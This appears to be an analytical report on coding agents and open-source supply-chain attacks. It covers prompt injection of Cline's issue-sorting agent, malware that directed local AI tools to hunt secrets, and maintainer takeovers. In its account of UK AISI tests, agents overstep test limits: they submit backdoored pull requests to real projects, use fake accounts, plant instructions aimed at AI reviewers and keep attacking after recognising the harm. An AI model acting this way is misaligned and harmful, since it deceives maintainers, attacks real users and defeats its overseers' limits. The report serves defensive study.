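An agent can add to the risk without installing extra packages if an attacker can use it to reach credentials or a build pipeline. Four public cases from August 2025 to October 2026 involved coding agents or the tools around them. In the Cline case, the attacker probably first got in through an agent that read strangers' bug reports. The attackers in the Nx and Cursor cases didn't need to trick an agent. In the PromptMink case, nobody has established whether an agent or a person chose the malicious package.

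### Text that an agent may obey

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The text may be in a bug report, a web page, a package's documentation or the output of a command. The attack works because a model receives its task and the material for that task as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow.

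Suppose the maintainers of `date-labels` have an agent sort incoming bug reports, which requires it to read text written by strangers. If a report includes a request addressed to the agent, the agent may treat it as part of the job and carry it out with whatever tools and credentials it has.

An update bot compares version numbers, such as 1.4.0 and 1.5.0, and proposes the higher one. It may copy the release notes into its pull request, but their content doesn't affect what it does next. An attacker who publishes a malicious 1.5.0 can get the bot to propose that version, but can't use the notes to make it do anything else. The bot's rules limit what an attacker can make it do, whereas an agent's limits come mainly from its tools, its credentials and whether a person must approve each step.

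Older programs can also run text as commands. The Nx attacker got in by putting commands in a pull request title, and an ordinary build job ran them. Gumbley and Ryan therefore draw too sharp a contrast between agents and older build tools, but the two flaws need different fixes. Developers can rewrite a faulty build job so that it always treats a title as plain data. An agent that sorts reports has to interpret their text, so its developers can't apply the same fix.

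Training can make a model ignore hostile instructions more often, but this is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an agent ignores 99 percent of such instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who plants one in each of 100 bug reports has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent available from npm or as a code editor extension. In December 2025 its maintainers added a build job in which Claude analysed each new issue (a public bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and that Claude could run commands while analysing it.

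*Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) describes how the security researcher Adnan Khan reported this flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The maintainers believed they had finished because the npm page they checked listed no active tokens.

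The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. Six days later, on 17 February, an intruder used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

The release installed OpenClaw, a separate, legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer. It changed nothing else, according to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which rates the severity as low. Cline published a clean version after just under eight hours and revoked the right token. The Hacker News cites StepSecurity's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. It also quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because the release didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

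Those 4,000 downloads are close to Cline's normal traffic. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Most people and programs that installed Cline's command-line version in that period may therefore have received the unauthorised release, although total downloads were probably above average because the period included busy weekday hours. The same entry quotes StepSecurity as detecting the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, so nearly all of the exposure came after detection.

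The intruder probably got the token through the issue-sorting agent. Cline's post-mortem describes a route from that agent's job to the publishing credentials, and The Hacker News treats the route as established. Khan called the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in but said the actual one was unclear. He had seen suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything. He had tested the flaw only on his own copy of the project, where Claude followed the hostile instructions in every attempt.

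If the attacker got in through the agent, the agent's role was to turn a stranger's bug report into commands on Cline's build system. Everything after the theft was conventional. Cline left a security report unanswered for more than five weeks, failed to revoke a stolen token and required only that token for publishing.

People disagree about which fix would have been enough. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's blog post, argues that Cline's later move to trusted publishing would alone have prevented the attack. But StepSecurity found from the registry's records that Cline's legitimate releases already carried provenance from an automated pipeline, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had none. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* concludes that the token let the attacker bypass an existing trusted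 publishing process. Plate's advice that maintainers turn on trusted publishing and also turn off publishing by token fits this evidence better.

### AI tools on the Nx victims' machines

The attack on Nx, a build tool with about 6 million installations a week, came six months earlier and began without an agent. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, traces the attack to a build job that ran commands from a pull request's title. The job could change the whole repository because Nx still had a default setting that GitHub had tightened for new projects in 2023. The attacker used this access to steal an npm token and, on 26 August 2025, published malicious versions of Nx that stayed available for four hours.

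The malware collected keys with ordinary code. It also started any AI command-line tools it found on the victim's computer and instructed them to look for sensitive files, then uploaded the results to public pages on the victim's GitHub account. News coverage emphasized this use of AI. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, measured how much the AI tools achieved, using data on more than a thousand of the 1,700 or more users whose secrets became public.

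About half the victims had at least one AI tool, most often Claude. Some tools had no working login or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of the requests to Google's Gemini failed because the tool could read only its working folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI tools delivered files in under a quarter of cases.

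Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware took through its AI search, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. Wiz saw no sign that the search had led to any theft of cryptocurrency. The AI tools also gave the malware no new access, since it was already running with the victim's rights.

Slow revocation probably did more harm. Wiz found that almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the pages exposing them. In a second wave, attackers used stolen tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, which also required no AI tool.

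These figures describe the tools of August 2025. Current agents are much better at finding things on a computer but may also refuse such requests more often, so a similar attack today could be more or less successful. According to Wiz, an attacker would use AI because it makes malware more flexible and possibly harder to detect, though it also adds ways to fail.

npm removed the malicious versions and revoked the project's tokens. Nx then adopted trusted publishing, with a person approving each release, and began requiring approval before any outsider's change could start its pipeline. Strumpflohner identifies one critical mistake, which was that anyone who got into the repository could also publish to npm. He also reports that the malicious versions lacked provenance, which helped Nx work out that they hadn't come from its pipeline, but npm let people install them anyway. Six months later,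 the unauthorised Cline release got through in the same way.

### A malicious package added with Claude's help

In the PromptMink case, the affected project's developers added the malicious package themselves, with help from a model, so nobody had to break in. The project, openpaw-graveyard, is an automated cryptocurrency trading program, apparently built for a hackathon. A change to its code on 28 February 2026 added the package, which was for launching new coins. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) reports that the package had no malicious code of its own but depended on another that stole configuration files and keys. The malware could give attackers access to users' wallets, though Pezo doesn't report a specific theft.

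The project's history lists Claude Opus as co-author of the change, which is evidence that the model helped write it but not that it chose the package. A developer may have named the package and asked Claude to connect it, or Claude may have searched for a suitable package and picked this one. The session log would show which happened. Pezo quotes neither the project's maintainer nor Anthropic, so the article's title credits Claude with more than the evidence supports.

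A second case is slightly more informative because the bot gave a reason for choosing the package. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a coin and that the same package had a function it needed. Its human owner also discussed this publicly, and could have suggested the package first.

Pezo, who works for ReversingLabs, infers that the attackers were targeting agents from the scale of the campaign, with 60 packages and more than 300 versions in seven months, and from documentation that praised each package at length. At one point he writes that agents "might have been" the real targets, but elsewhere he describes the packages as more successful at fooling agents than people. Two known users are far too few to support that comparison. ReversingLabs sells security software and also uses the article to promote a free scanning service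 that agents can connect to.

A person who installed the package would have got the same malware. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that it had earlier linked to fake job interviews that gave developers malicious packages as part of a coding test. Pezo thinks the new element is that attackers can test a lure on a model before they publish it. They can't do this with a particular human target. Because many developers use the same few models, a lure that works once may work widely, just as several models invent the same package names.

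As Pezo describes it, this was persuasion more than prompt injection. The documentation advertised a package that seemed to fit the task, and a person or an agent might not have noticed anything wrong. When npm took down an early data-stealing package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and changed the coin package to depend on it. The coin package itself contained nothing malicious, so its reputation could keep growing.

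### The tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Developers who use Cursor can add extensions from its marketplace, including one for Claude Code. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of that extension was available there for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, reports that at most 5,000 users were affected.

The tampered extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up permanent remote access. Cursor reported that the remote access would have failed on most machines, because it needed administrator rights and the malicious code contained errors. The company removed the extension, closed the marketplace while rebuilding it with new keys, and worked with a hosting provider to take the attacker's server offline. It also warned users that uninstalling the extension might leave parts of the malware running, and told them to replace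 any credentials the malware could have accessed.

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company it used to train and run models. The key gave read-only access to stored traces, records of what coding agents had read and done, mostly in 2025. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that some traces still contained credentials, which the attacker used to enter more of Cursor's systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) adds that the attacker reached customer data.

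The attacker then put the altered copies directly into the storage from which the marketplace served extensions, according to a Cursor statement quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic's release process was not involved, and Cursor found no evidence of tampering with the official distribution.

According to Cursor, fewer than 0.05 percent of users had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01 percent of customers had credentials compromised. The records stolen from this small share were still enough to lead the attacker to the marketplace.

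The explanation of how the attacker got in comes from Cursor. An early outside analysis, Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), examined registry records and the first claims about distribution, but it appeared two weeks before Cursor named Fireworks. Cursor has an obvious interest in tracing the start of the breach to a supplier, though it also accepts that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

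The attack depended on the session logs that agents leave and didn't require anyone to deceive an agent. When an agent opens a settings file or prints the output of a command, any key it contains can end up in the log. Build logs have long leaked secrets in a similar way, but an agent's session logs can cover nearly everything a developer works on. This complicates the case for using session logs to count how many malicious releases agents install. Companies that keep these logs need to remove the keys first.

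### Was excess privilege the real cause?

People who hold the pipeline view can reply that the problem in these cases was access that nobody should have granted, and that the agent was incidental. One way to test this is to ask whether each compromise would still have happened without the agent, and whether it would have happened with the agent but without the unneeded access.

| Case | No agent, same access | Same agent, no unneeded access |
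|---|---|---|
| Nx | Same way in and nearly all the same losses | The faulty build job could not have led to a release |
| Cline | A stranger's issue could not have run commands through the sorting job | A hostile issue could have caused little more than a wrong label or reply |
| PromptMink | A person could still have chosen the package | The malware could still have reached the wallet keys |
| Cursor | No agent traces to steal, though other logs might have held keys | Traces without credentials would probably have led nowhere |

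The reply is right about Nx and largely right about Cursor. It is half right about Cline, because removing either the agent or its ability to run commands would have closed the suspected route. Command access was easier to give up, since the agent could still have sorted issues with only the permissions Khan recommended, which were to read files and use a few GitHub functions.

The reply applies least well to PromptMink. A program that trades cryptocurrency has to hold the keys to a wallet, so the malware didn't depend on anyone granting too much access. The mistake was choosing the package, and narrower permissions don't help anyone choose better. They may limit the damage from a bad choice, for example by restricting where the program can send data.

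The Cline and Cursor cases also show that a maintainer who checks only the list of permissions can miss dangerous indirect access. Cline's sorting job could only read the project's code and edit issues, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published nightly releases. The key held by Fireworks was read-only, but the traces it gave access to contained keys to other systems.

Khan argues that agents may reduce the effort needed to reach a build pipeline, though he does not claim that the individual weaknesses were new. An attacker previously had to contribute code, compromise a maintainer or find a faulty job, while an agent with broad tools may let anyone with a GitHub account try by opening an issue. Chris Hughes of the security company Zenity drew a similar lesson from the Cline case, telling The Hacker News that the industry should treat agents as "privileged actors that require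 governance".

An agent needs some of that privilege to be useful. The café's agent has to install packages and run tests to repair code that an upgrade breaks, but it doesn't need a publishing token or the customers' booking data. The pipeline view is most convincing about this unneeded access, which people often leave available to an agent because it is on the same machine. The view is less helpful when the task itself involves acting on text from strangers, as when an agent reads a bug report and writes the fix.

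So far, attackers have rarely needed an agent to get in. The six larger attacks from September 2025 to August 2026 began with deceived maintainers, stolen credentials or faulty pipelines. But Cline came close to a much worse outcome. The vulnerable job was public for seven weeks, and Cline had announced 5 million installations of its editor extension. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. Khan counters that the credentials for nightly versions could also publish production ones, so a thief could have skipped the approval and sent malware to every user whose extension updated automatically.

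## Can maintainers still catch a hostile contributor?

A maintainer can refuse a malicious pull request from a stranger, as one did in July 2026 when an AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real project. Review gives much less protection once a hostile contributor becomes a maintainer, because they can then approve and publish changes alone. The attackers behind event-stream and XZ Utils, the two best-known takeovers, both gained that authority before adding malicious code. In both cases, users discovered the code through its side effects.

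### Attackers who became maintainers

event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, had nearly two million downloads a week in 2018. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and earned nothing from it. When someone using the name right9ctrl offered by email to take it over, Tarr handed over the publishing rights.

In September 2018 the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that depended on another package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. A malicious version of flatmap-stream came out in early October, and new installations of event-stream began to fetch it because the dependency's version range allowed it. The malicious code did nothing on most machines. It targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet application that used event-stream, and tried to steal the keys of customers with large balances.

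The malicious code used an outdated encryption function, so newer versions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, printed a warning. Developers looked for the source of the warning, and in late November a student, Ayrton Sparling, publicly reported the suspicious code. npm removed the package about seven weeks after the malicious version came out. Copay's makers released a clean version and told customers to move their money to new wallets.

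The XZ Utils takeover required far more patience. Lasse Collin maintained this compression tool, which most Linux systems include, largely alone as an unpaid hobby. An account named Jia Tan sent its first change in October 2021. In spring 2022, other accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Researchers who later studied the messages suspect these accounts were part of the same operation. Jia Tan kept sending useful changes and by March 2023 was publishing releases.

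Two releases of XZ Utils in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor into some Linux machines through their remote login service. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so reading the repository alone would not have revealed the whole attack.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code while measuring database performance. Remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published the finding on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release and long after a cooldown of a few days would have ended. Linux distributions returned to earlier versions, and Collin later removed the malicious code. The code had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable editions that most servers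 run.

Tarr and Collin each had to decide whether to trust a person with a project. The obvious evidence is the contributor's past work, but an attacker also has good reason to do useful work first.

Other maintainers have refused similar approaches. Two weeks after Freund's announcement, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported a series of suspicious emails from people who wanted to become maintainers of a popular project despite having done little for it. The foundation gave none of them access. Failed attempts like this seldom become news, so the famous cases may make maintainers look easier to fool than they are. However, undetected takeovers are missing from the record too.

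A legitimate maintainer can also sabotage a project. In January 2022 Marak Squires, the author of the npm packages colors and faker, deliberately broke both. He had earlier complained about large companies using free work without paying for it. The new version of colors printed endless nonsense, and the new version of faker contained no working code. Nobody else had to approve either release, so review could not have stopped them. The sabotage disrupted thousands of projects, including a development kit from Amazon, but stole nothing. People noticed quickly because their programs stopped working. They went back to earlier versions of colors, and volunteers continued faker under a new name.

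### Agents among the contributors

Agents can now build the kind of record maintainers use to judge a contributor. An account named Kai Gritun appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026 and within two weeks had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Maintainers had accepted 23 of its changes across 22 of those projects. The account also approached Nx, the build tool that had malicious releases six months earlier.

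The account's profile did not disclose that it belonged to an agent. Nolan Lawson, an open-source maintainer, found out only because the agent sent an email offering its services. TechNadu reports that the agent was looking for paid work and used its accepted changes as proof of competence. Nobody has reported malicious code in those changes. Accepting a sound fix is not necessarily a failure of review, though the article's title makes it sound like one. The reviewers were checking code and may have had no reason to ask who wrote it.

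Kai Gritun's speed is more worrying than the account's secrecy. Jia Tan took about a year and a half to get from a first change to publishing releases of one project, while Kai Gritun submitted changes to 95 projects in two weeks. Getting one fix accepted is still far from getting publishing rights, and most of the 95 projects had accepted nothing. But an attacker who can run many such accounts needs only one maintainer tired enough to hand over a project, as Tarr was.

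Contribution records are also becoming less reliable. Maintainers of OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, told GitHub in interviews that people were copying existing pull requests. Someone who checks only the number of contributions could mistake these people for experienced developers.

In February 2026 an agent also put public pressure on a maintainer. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed its pull request for a minor speed improvement. Willison reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) treats the agent's authorship as an allegation. The pull request was not known to contain anything harmful, but volunteers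 who expect a public attack after each refusal may refuse less often.

### The UK test of July 2026

The best evidence on review of a hostile agent's code comes from an accident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI was testing whether seven models could break into simulated networks and retrieve protected data. Its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* shows that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

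Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the security company Socket, describes the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and a coincidental match led it to an unrelated open-source project. It wrongly concluded that machines in the exercise would download the project's next release. It then opened a pull request that combined a real bug fix with malicious code, and used fake accounts to press for approval.

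Another GitHub user became suspicious, ran the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer. The maintainer closed the pull request, so the code never reached the project's users. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code in its summary, but in Gooding's account the outsider's warning came first. The outsider had no duty to check the code, and a small project with few followers may not attract anyone willing to do so.

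AISI ran the test under conditions that ordinary users don't have. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. Nobody told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the instructions put the intended route into the network off limits. That may have pushed the agents toward other routes, but AISI found similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

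According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI nevertheless considered the run its clearest example of an agent persistently acting in potentially deceptive ways toward a real person without being specifically told to. AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. It stopped the runs within an hour of the security alert, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

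Some of the agents' other actions took effect without human review. In another run, Mythos 5 put malicious package information into repositories that Dependabot was processing, and the code ran in at least 53 of the bot's containers. Gooding reports no escape from those containers, so isolation limited the damage.

Mythos 5 also bypassed review in a separate test by Anthropic, when it published a malicious package directly on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. An agent that can publish its own package can get code onto other people's machines without persuading a maintainer, although a new package usually reaches fewer users than an established one.

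### What the follow-up studies found

UK AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces an investigation into alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its users intend and respects the limits they set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs.

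In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the main incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet access. They started the simulation just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They also edited the summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of edits, although when asked directly it usually said that this would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

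Anthropic's replays were more encouraging at an earlier stage. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points, but in 13 percent when researchers edited its previous reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent with edits showing that the developers were real.

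The two sets of results are consistent if warnings work mainly before an agent has committed to an attack. AISI tested a later point, when Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and prepared the code. The researchers also made different edits, so timing may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, maintainers probably shouldn't expect a hostile agent to stop when they tell it that real people use the project.

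Mythos 5 also treated ordinary features of the project as evidence that the maintainer was fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of faulty argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude. Others were that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools or welcomed contributions, and that the maintainer had merged pull requests within about a minute of opening them. Many real projects with a single maintainer and a coding agent have these features.

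The AISI team then tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the incident was unusual. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
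| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly concluded that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might conclude that the attack would work and go ahead. Practical obstacles also stopped Mythos 5 in some runs, for example when it couldn't create the email and GitHub accounts it needed. Checks on new accounts can therefore stop some malicious pull requests before they reach a maintainer.

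Several of the rates should be read with caution. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate of attempted attacks could be too low. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real project. An AI model also simulated the outside world, including the people in it, so the study measures how often agents attempt such attacks but does not estimate how often human reviewers would catch them.

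XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' better behavior, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that its task might be an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. The improvement helps maintainers only if it continues when an agent believes its target is real.

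Filters might stop an attack even if a model's own judgement fails. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which a different monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Attackers can also run downloadable models without any company's filters, so maintainers can't rely on filters to stop every hostile agent.

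### One refusal and a growing queue

The July test could be read as a success for review. Mythos 5 had more than a day to pursue a single project and could invent supporters, yet two people stopped it by ordinary means. One tested suspicious code in isolation, and the other refused to merge it. AISI credits human judgement and caution about AI-generated code with preventing the worst outcomes.

AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One caught attempt is weak evidence of how often maintainers catch them. If maintainers caught only one in five such pull requests, they would still have a 20 percent chance of catching the first one. Catching a new pull request from an unknown account also doesn't show that they would catch someone like Jia Tan, who had spent years on the project.

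Volume could matter more than skill. A single agent running all year and spending 34.5 hours on each project could make about 250 attempts. If maintainers caught 99 percent of them, two or three would succeed. The number might be lower, because GitHub would suspend accounts and one exposed attempt would help people recognise the next. But an attacker could also run many agents at once. Gooding expects projects with few people to struggle if agents try the same approach across many repositories.

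*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*, a 2026 account by a maintainer of Perl packages, illustrates how much work an agent can create for a reviewer, even when the reviewer wants the changes. The maintainer used an agent that could work through a list of tasks overnight. In three weeks, the maintainer reviewed and merged 575 pull requests across 20 repositories and published 58 releases. The changes fixed memory leaks, security holes and other old bugs, which is the kind of benefit the faster-patching view predicts.

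That is about 27 pull requests a day, which would take more than four and a half hours to review at ten minutes each. The maintainer had asked for these changes and knew where they came from. A project that receives the same number from strangers also has to consider whether any are hostile, and it can't assume that small changes are safe.

Axios reports that low-quality AI submissions have mainly affected the most popular projects, which have more people and money to deal with them. Maintainers of smaller projects fear they will be next. These projects may be more exposed to a takeover than to a bad pull request. Tarr and Collin each maintained a widely used package with little help, and a maintainer in that position would especially welcome a contributor who offers to clear a growing queue.

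Maintainers are responding by using AI to review AI contributions. Val Alexander, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that Copilot reviews every pull request from an AI and explains what each file does. Such a tool doesn't get tired, so it can read every line of every submission and might notice a malicious change that a person would skim past.

AI reviewers also give attackers a new target. Anthropic examined eight other runs from the July test, and XenoSpectrum reports that in five of them Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for it. As with Cline's issue-sorting agent, narrow permissions would limit the damage. The worst result would be a bad review, unless the project merges changes automatically.

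Projects have also written rules for AI contributions. Matplotlib was not accepting submissions from AI agents when Shambaugh closed the pull request. The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, a program that simulates computers, decided in 2025 to decline them. Fedora allows AI assistance if contributors take responsibility for the result, and asks them to disclose substantial use. Projects adopted these rules mainly because of concerns about copyright, quality and reviewers' time.

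Rules on AI submissions do little to identify attackers, who have no reason to disclose anything. Kai Gritun's profile did not mention an agent, and Mythos 5 posed as several people. A clear rule can still leave maintainers more time for other submissions, because they can close one they recognise as AI without examining the code or arguing about its merits.

A project can go further and accept pull requests only from people it already knows. This would shrink the queue and shut out accounts like the ones Mythos 5 created. But it would also keep out newcomers, including the future maintainers an overworked project needs, and make established accounts more valuable to attackers, who could steal one or spend two years building one, as Jia Tan did.

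## Should new releases be delayed or installed at once?

Waiting one to three days before installing new releases would have kept out nearly all the malicious ones in the best-documented attacks that used stolen credentials. This delay has few drawbacks if announced security fixes are exempt. The case for waiting a week or longer is weaker. Where the delay is set also matters for coding agents, because a delay set in an update bot does not affect commands that an agent runs itself.

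### Where the delay applies

A cooldown skips a release until a set time has passed since its publication. With a three-day cooldown, the café's site would stay on `zone-table` 2.3.1 when the malicious 2.3.2 came out. Cooldowns were first meant to protect against broken builds. Tanaka and colleagues trace them to a 2019 Renovate setting that kept projects from adopting a release its publisher might soon withdraw. The settings that followed in 2025 and 2026 target malicious releases.

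An update bot applies a cooldown by waiting before it opens a pull request for a new release. GitHub announced a three-day default for Dependabot's version updates in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* on 14 July 2026. Security updates are exempt, and a project can set a different delay or none.

A bot's cooldown can miss transitive dependencies, which enter the lockfile along with the package the bot is updating. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* lists this as a limit of Dependabot's setting. According to Renovate's *minimum release age*, Renovate addresses this in npm projects by giving npm a cut-off date when it generates the lockfile, so npm ignores newer releases of any package, including transitive dependencies.

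A cooldown built into a package manager limits which versions the package manager can choose, whether a person or a coding agent runs it. This feature spread quickly in 2026. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that, over sixteen weeks of updates, more tools added release-age cooldowns than any other new feature. These tools included npm, Yarn and Ruby's Bundler. In October, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Rust's package manager would get an optional cooldown.

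These settings differ in strictness. Since version 11, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has by default waited one day before installing a new release. But Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that if no acceptable version is old enough, pnpm installs one less than a day old. In recent versions of pnpm, if the project sets the cooldown explicitly, the installation fails instead.

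A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt cites an Nx postmortem in which an old version of pnpm had ignored the setting. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose Dependabot file contained `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, which delayed nothing. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting.

Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an "upload queue", in which a registry holds back each release before anyone can download it. Companies can already build something similar. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy, a server between the company and the public registries, that holds npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Those that Jurković checked were all normal releases of popular tools, as expected when malicious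 releases are rare.

SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. This rule supports cooldowns. Without it, someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and a cooldown that checked only the release's age would let the file through. SC Media reports no confirmed attack of this kind on PyPI.

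| Where the cooldown is | Does it apply when an agent installs a package itself? |
|---|---|
| Update bot | No |
| Package manager, set for one project | Yes, inside that project, unless the agent changes or overrides the setting |
| Package manager, set for the whole machine | Yes, for that package manager, with the same exception |
| Company proxy | Yes, if the machine can't reach the public registry directly |
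| Public registry | Yes |

GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an infection at one company during the LiteLLM attack. A coding agent decided to update the lockfile of a machine-learning experiment, and the update downloaded and ran the malicious release. Nobody monitored the part of the company's systems where the experiment ran, and people noticed the malware only because the machine was unusually busy. The infection at FutureSearch came through a plugin's ordinary installation rather than an agent's own decision.

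A machine-wide cooldown in the package manager would have affected that agent, as would a proxy that the machine had to use, but a cooldown in Dependabot would not. GitGuardian warns that an agent may fetch packages from a public registry even when the company normally uses a private copy, so a proxy works reliably only if the network blocks direct access to the public registry. People can bypass project settings just as easily. Paterson points out that a single `pip install litellm` run outside the project would have been enough to infect a careful developer.

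Agents complicate delays because developers expect them to get past errors. Several package managers let users override the delay for a single installation, which is useful for an urgent fix, but an agent whose installation is refused could use the same option to finish its task. If a proxy enforces the delay and the agent has no permission to change it, the protection does not depend on the agent's judgement.

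### What a short wait would have stopped

Woodruff's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) made the argument that popularized cooldowns. Woodruff examined ten attacks, eight of which had attack windows of less than a week. A seven-day wait would therefore have prevented most of them from reaching users, and a 14-day wait all but one, though the sample was small and hand-picked. GitHub's review of 21 incidents similarly concluded that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases, but it gives no count.

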